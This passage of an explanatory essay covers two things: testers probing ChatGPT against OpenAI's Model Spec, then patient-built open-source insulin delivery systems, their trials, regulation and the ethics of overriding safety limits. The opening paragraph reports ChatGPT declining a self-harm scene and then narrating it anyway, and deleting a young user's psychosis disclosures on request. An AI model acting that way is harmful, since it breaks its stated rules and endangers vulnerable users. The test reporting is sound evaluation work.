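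Publishing the rules still helps people challenge ChatGPT's behaviour, because they can compare it with OpenAI's own standard, the Model Spec. When a tester asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined, but in the next sentence it began narrating the scene in the first person. Another tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media could call both replies breaches of the Model Spec without first persuading anyone to share its own values.

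It could not make OpenAI act on them. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment before publication and has since changed a help article to tell parents that alerts take about three hours to start working after they link an account.

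## Insulin controllers that patients rebuilt for themselves

Unlike ChatGPT's users, some people with type 1 diabetes changed the rules of their machines themselves, by rewriting the software that doses them.

Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease must take insulin for life. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose too far, which can lead to confusion, seizures or death within hours. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, within a day or so.

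An automated insulin delivery system takes over part of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm on a phone or pump predicts future levels, and the pump raises, lowers or suspends its steady background dose, typically every five minutes. Early systems could only withhold insulin, as Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fully closed-loop systems*. Later ones also add insulin when glucose is heading too high, but users of commercial systems still need to enter their meals for the best results.

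### Targets, maximum doses and suspension

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an iPhone app called Tidepool Loop in January 2023. The maker's summary for the FDA, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, shows which settings a user can change and by how much. Glucose levels are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Setting | What it controls | Range the app allows | Range without a warning |
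|---|---|---|---|
| Correction range | The glucose level the app aims for | 87 to 180 | 100 to 115 |
| Glucose safety limit | The level below which the app suspends insulin | 67 to 110 | 74 to 80 |
| Maximum doses | The largest background rate and the largest single dose | Set initially by the prescriber | Not stated |

The allowed ranges are hard limits, while the narrower ones are soft limits that the user can exceed after a warning. If the current glucose reading or any prediction for the next six hours is below the safety limit, the app's safety override suspends background insulin. The app also will not recommend an extra dose, but the user can still order one by hand.

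The app can suspend insulin by mistake, for example if a sleeper lies on her sensor and it gives a falsely low reading. She then misses insulin she needs, and her glucose rises. Designers also choose between errors when they decide how far ahead a system predicts. A six-hour prediction leaves more time to prevent a low than a shorter one, but it is more likely to be wrong. Control-IQ, the rival system that Tidepool compared with its app, predicted only 30 minutes ahead, and its targets were "not customizable" apart from separate modes for sleep and exercise.

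### Choosing a higher target

In an invented example, a controller keeps a woman's glucose at an average of 140, and her readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35. She is low (below 70) for about 2.3% of the day, or 33 minutes, and high (above 180) for about 12.7%, or three hours.

If she raises her target so that her average becomes 155 and the spread stays the same, she spends 11 minutes low and about five hours and 40 minutes high. That is 22 fewer minutes of low glucose and two hours and 40 more minutes of high glucose. The higher target is better if a minute of low glucose is more than about seven times as bad for her as a minute of high glucose.

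A woman who lives alone and no longer feels her lows coming on might put the ratio far above seven. Someone who wakes at the first symptom and already has some eye damage might put it lower. A doctor can tell either of them what ten years of high glucose is likely to do, but not how much she dreads a low in her sleep. The harm from both highs and lows falls mainly on the patient, so the case for letting an informed adult choose is much stronger than it was for a driver's braking threshold. Driving is an exception because a low at the wheel can kill other people, but she could raise her glucose target for the journey.

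Manufacturers have their own reason to prefer high glucose targets, because investigators can often trace a severe episode of low blood sugar to a particular dose, while nobody can trace kidney disease twenty years later to a controller's setting. A hard lower limit on the target can still be useful if it catches typing errors and misunderstandings, but refusing a setting that an adult has chosen with full knowledge is hard paternalism.

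*First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* tested a commercial system, Omnipod 5, on 36 people. Children spent 71% of their time between 70 and 180 with a target of 110, 62% with a target of 130 and 65% with a target of 140. The results at 110 and 130 fit the example, but the result at 140 does not. Participants spent only three days at each assigned target. They used 110 only if they chose it, so the children who did well at 110 may have been those whose diabetes was easier to control.

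### The people who were not waiting

The first complaint was that early glucose sensors displayed their readings only on the manufacturer's receiver, so a parent at work could not see a child's glucose at school. In 2013 John Costik, an engineer whose young son had diabetes, wrote software to send the readings to the internet. Other parents and patients developed the idea into Nightscout, which O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) describe in *Transformations in Diabetes Care* as effectively the first remote monitoring system for people with diabetes. Their movement took the name #WeAreNotWaiting. O'Donnell belongs to it, so the article is an insider's account as well as a study.

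Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, was afraid of sleeping through her sensor's alarm, which she could not make louder. She had "no medical or technology background whatsoever", according to *From digital health to learning health systems*. With her partner Scott Leibrand and others, she began by improving the alarm, then added predictions, and eventually connected the predictions to her pump so that it adjusted the dose itself. They waived their proprietary rights and released the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, which is open source, so anyone may read and change the code. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb, whose daughter has diabetes, developed a second algorithm, Loop, for the iPhone.

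Companies were working on the same problem, but O'Donnell and Quigley report that a commercial system could take more than eight years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the market. Medtronic's 670G, the first commercial system to both raise and lower background insulin, reached American patients in 2017. Its glucose target was 120 mg/dL, which users could change only temporarily, to 150 for exercise. Users of the open systems could choose their own targets. When they later asked for better control after meals, developers added small, frequent extra doses that let some people stop entering meals altogether.

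Nobody knows how many people use these systems. O'Donnell and Quigley say more than 10,000 do. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, cite 3,262 people who had reported their use by March 2024, but think the true number is higher.

### The CREATE trial

Until 2022, most of the evidence came from people who had chosen the systems, who may be unusually skilled or motivated. The CREATE trial in New Zealand addressed this by assigning patients at random. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues gave 44 people a modified version of AndroidAPS, which runs the OpenAPS algorithm on a phone, while another 53 used a pump and a sensor with no automatic link between them (*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, 2022). About half of the 97 participants were children aged 7 to 15. According to The Hospitalist, most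 participants had never used automated delivery.

The main measure was the share of time spent between 70 and 180 in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial:

| Group | At the start | At 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated delivery | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, people using the automated system spent 14 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or nearly three and a half more hours each day. Children and adults benefited alike. No participant had severe low blood sugar or an episode of ketoacidosis. Two people using the automated system withdrew because of connection problems.

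This is strong evidence that the algorithm works, including for people who did not seek it out. It does not show that open-source systems are better than commercial ones, because the comparison group had no automation. Participants also received a chosen version of the software and a pump to go with it, so the trial did not test how well people build a system at home. The 44 participants had no severe lows in 24 weeks, but that is only about 20 years of combined use, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 severe lows per 100 years of use.

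### Evidence since CREATE

In a smaller randomised trial, 20 adults used AndroidAPS for four weeks. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, judged the results similar to those of commercial systems and saw no safety concerns. De Bock had led CREATE, so their opinion is not wholly independent.

Hejla and colleagues made a more direct comparison in British Columbia, using the records of 143 young people on open-source systems and 55 on a commercial one. Time in range did not differ significantly at any point over 18 months, and each group had one episode of severe low blood sugar. The patients were not randomly assigned, and only 63 of the 198 still had time-in-range data at 18 months. A diabetes clinic had also built and supported the open-source systems, so the result is more reassuring about the software than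 about a parent working alone.

The CLOSE-IT trial tested what happens when AndroidAPS users stop entering their meals. Lal and colleagues report preliminary results in which people who stopped spent 66% of their time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, or about half an hour a day, and could be due to chance. A teenager who hates counting carbohydrates might gladly accept that loss even if her doctor might not. In January 2026 no company had clearance to sell a system for use without entering meals, so only people on open-source systems could make that choice outside a trial.

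Severe lows are too rare for small trials to measure, so the larger observational study of Loop is useful even though it had no control group. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users for six months and found that time in range rose from 67% to 73%. Tidepool's summary for the FDA covers a longer period of the same study and reports 22.6 severe lows per 100 years of use among new users, compared with 181.5 in the three months before they started.

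That fall is probably exaggerated, because people may turn to a new system after a few bad months and would often have improved anyway. In their first three months, 5% of users had a severe low, close to the 6% in an American patient registry. Commercial trials have reported far lower rates. In *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 224 people using Omnipod 5 had seven severe lows over about two years, or roughly two per 100 years of use. The Loop study excluded nobody for recent severe lows and surveyed participants about them every week, which would raise its count, but the systems may also differ in safety.

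### Warnings, liability and children

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients not to use diabetes devices it had not authorised (FDA, 2019). A patient had accidentally overdosed on insulin while using an unauthorised sensor with an unauthorised dosing system, and needed medical attention. The agency could not tell whether the sensor gave wrong readings or the software misread them, according to a statement in Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019).

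That uncertainty supports the FDA's main objection, that parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) notes that the agency had generally approved the components of home-built systems individually, but that nobody had submitted the combinations for testing. One overdose doesn't show how often such accidents happen, and users can reply that treating diabetes by hand is dangerous too. They already make dozens of dosing decisions a day, sometimes when tired or ill. But unlike one patient's arithmetic error, an error in shared code can reach thousands of people.

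Users also point out that anyone can inspect their code, while companies keep their algorithms secret. This openness helps only if competent people inspect the code, and Lal and colleagues acknowledge that few specialists understand both diabetes and the algorithm well enough to tune its many settings. A trial of one version also does not show that the next is safe. Tidepool needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety, but a volunteer developer can publish such a change overnight.

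Early home-built systems relied on older Medtronic pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices. Medtronic recalled those pumps in 2019 because a stranger could have used the same weakness to change someone's dose. That was a good reason, but the recall also shut out patients who were using the weakness to treat themselves.

Liability worries doctors and manufacturers more than it worries many users. *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains that open-source licences usually deny liability and warranty. An injured user may therefore have nobody to sue. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) described the legal and risk frameworks for these systems as undefined for clinicians, manufacturers and regulators. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Roche and Dexcom, which make diabetes devices. An adult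 can knowingly give up her right to compensation, but that does not settle what her doctor should do when she asks for help with the settings.

A child cannot accept these risks for herself. Her parents can reply that she did not consent to the standard treatment either, and that they already decide every dose. This is a good reason to let parents use a system with evidence behind it (CREATE and the Canadian study both included children), but a weaker reason to let them try new code on her. Parents may also weigh the two harms differently from their child. A father terrified of lows at night may choose a high glucose target, and his daughter will live with any resulting damage long after she leaves home. As she grows up, she should have more say over the setting.

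### From a warning to a licensed product

*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* records that professional bodies at first advised doctors against recommending home-built systems. An international consensus statement later affirmed the systems' safety and effectiveness. According to Hejla and colleagues, the American and European diabetes associations now recommend that professionals support patients who choose them, which doctors can do without recommending the systems. A commentary on the CREATE trial in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) adds that clinicians must be willing to learn from their patients.

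Tidepool, a non-profit led by Howard Look, whose daughter has diabetes, sought FDA clearance for Loop. It announced the project in 2018, applied by the end of 2020, and received clearance a little over two years later. Much of the evidence came from people who had built Loop themselves, and the FDA accepted that evidence even though it had warned the public about unauthorised systems. According to Tidepool, Tidepool Loop was the first cleared system with a target range adjustable from 87 to 180.

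The official version was more restrictive than the original. Tidepool added the limits in the table above and defined its intended users as people aged six or over who used one of two insulins and kept within those limits at least 90% of the time. Only 175 of the 872 people in the study qualified. The summary does not report how many of the others did not qualify because of their settings, but participants were clearly using Loop in many ways that the product would not allow.

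The study also does not show that the limits made anyone safer. The 175 people had 42.3 severe lows per 100 years of use, nearly twice the rate among all new users. A few people had most of these lows, so the comparison does not show that the limits did harm either. The group was also narrow, as 91% were white and 88% had a university degree or came from a household where someone did. The FDA was still unsure how the app would perform among a broader group of patients and planned to order a study after the app went on sale.

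After the app was cleared, users would still have to wait for a compatible pump, MedTech Dive reported. Medtronic and Insulet, the pump makers that had worked with Tidepool, did not take part in the launch. The algorithm instead reached the market through the engineering company DEKA, which built a copy of it into its own pump. In simulations of about a million days, the copy's results were equivalent to the original's in 99.76% of cases, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The pump went on sale in the United States in 2025 under the name twiist.

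DEKA's version has the same adjustable range, which gives users the wide choice of targets they wanted. But it works only with pumps and sensors that the company has validated, and users can't alter the code. Other companies offer less choice. Omnipod 5 lets users choose targets from 110 to 150, and Lal and colleagues still describe the prevailing commercial design as "one-size-fits-all".

### Where users cannot rebuild the machine

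Rebuilding a safety override is easiest to defend when the operator bears most of the risk, understands the machine and can get the parts. Many adults with diabetes met all three conditions. They had years of practice dosing their own insulin, and they could see the effect of a change in their glucose readings within hours.

Even so, the opportunity was unequal. Among new users in the Loop study, 71% lived in households with an income of at least $100,000. Lack of expertise was easier to overcome than lack of money, because most users did not write the code and experienced volunteers helped them install it. The Canadian clinic went further by building the systems for its patients. But a pump and a supply of sensors still cost a lot, especially for people without insurance.

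A driver annoyed by false braking might have the skill to rewrite his car's software, but the cyclist in front of him would share the risk of any mistake. There is a good case for letting him inspect the code and propose a correction, but someone who also answers to the cyclist should approve the change before he drives. The same applies to an airline pilot, who shares the danger with her passengers and could not lawfully have altered MCAS even if she had known about it.

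A powered wheelchair is more like an insulin pump when its user lives alone. In a care home, other residents bear some of the risk, the home may own the chair, and a user with dementia may not be able to judge a new setting. Her family could ask an engineer to shorten the stopping distance, but they would need the home's permission and should consult the residents she might hit.

A pedestrian who thinks cars brake too late for people on foot meets only one of the conditions that favour rebuilding, which is that she bears the risk. She does not know how the software works and has no right to open a stranger's car. Even if she improved one car, she would still face the same risk from all the others.
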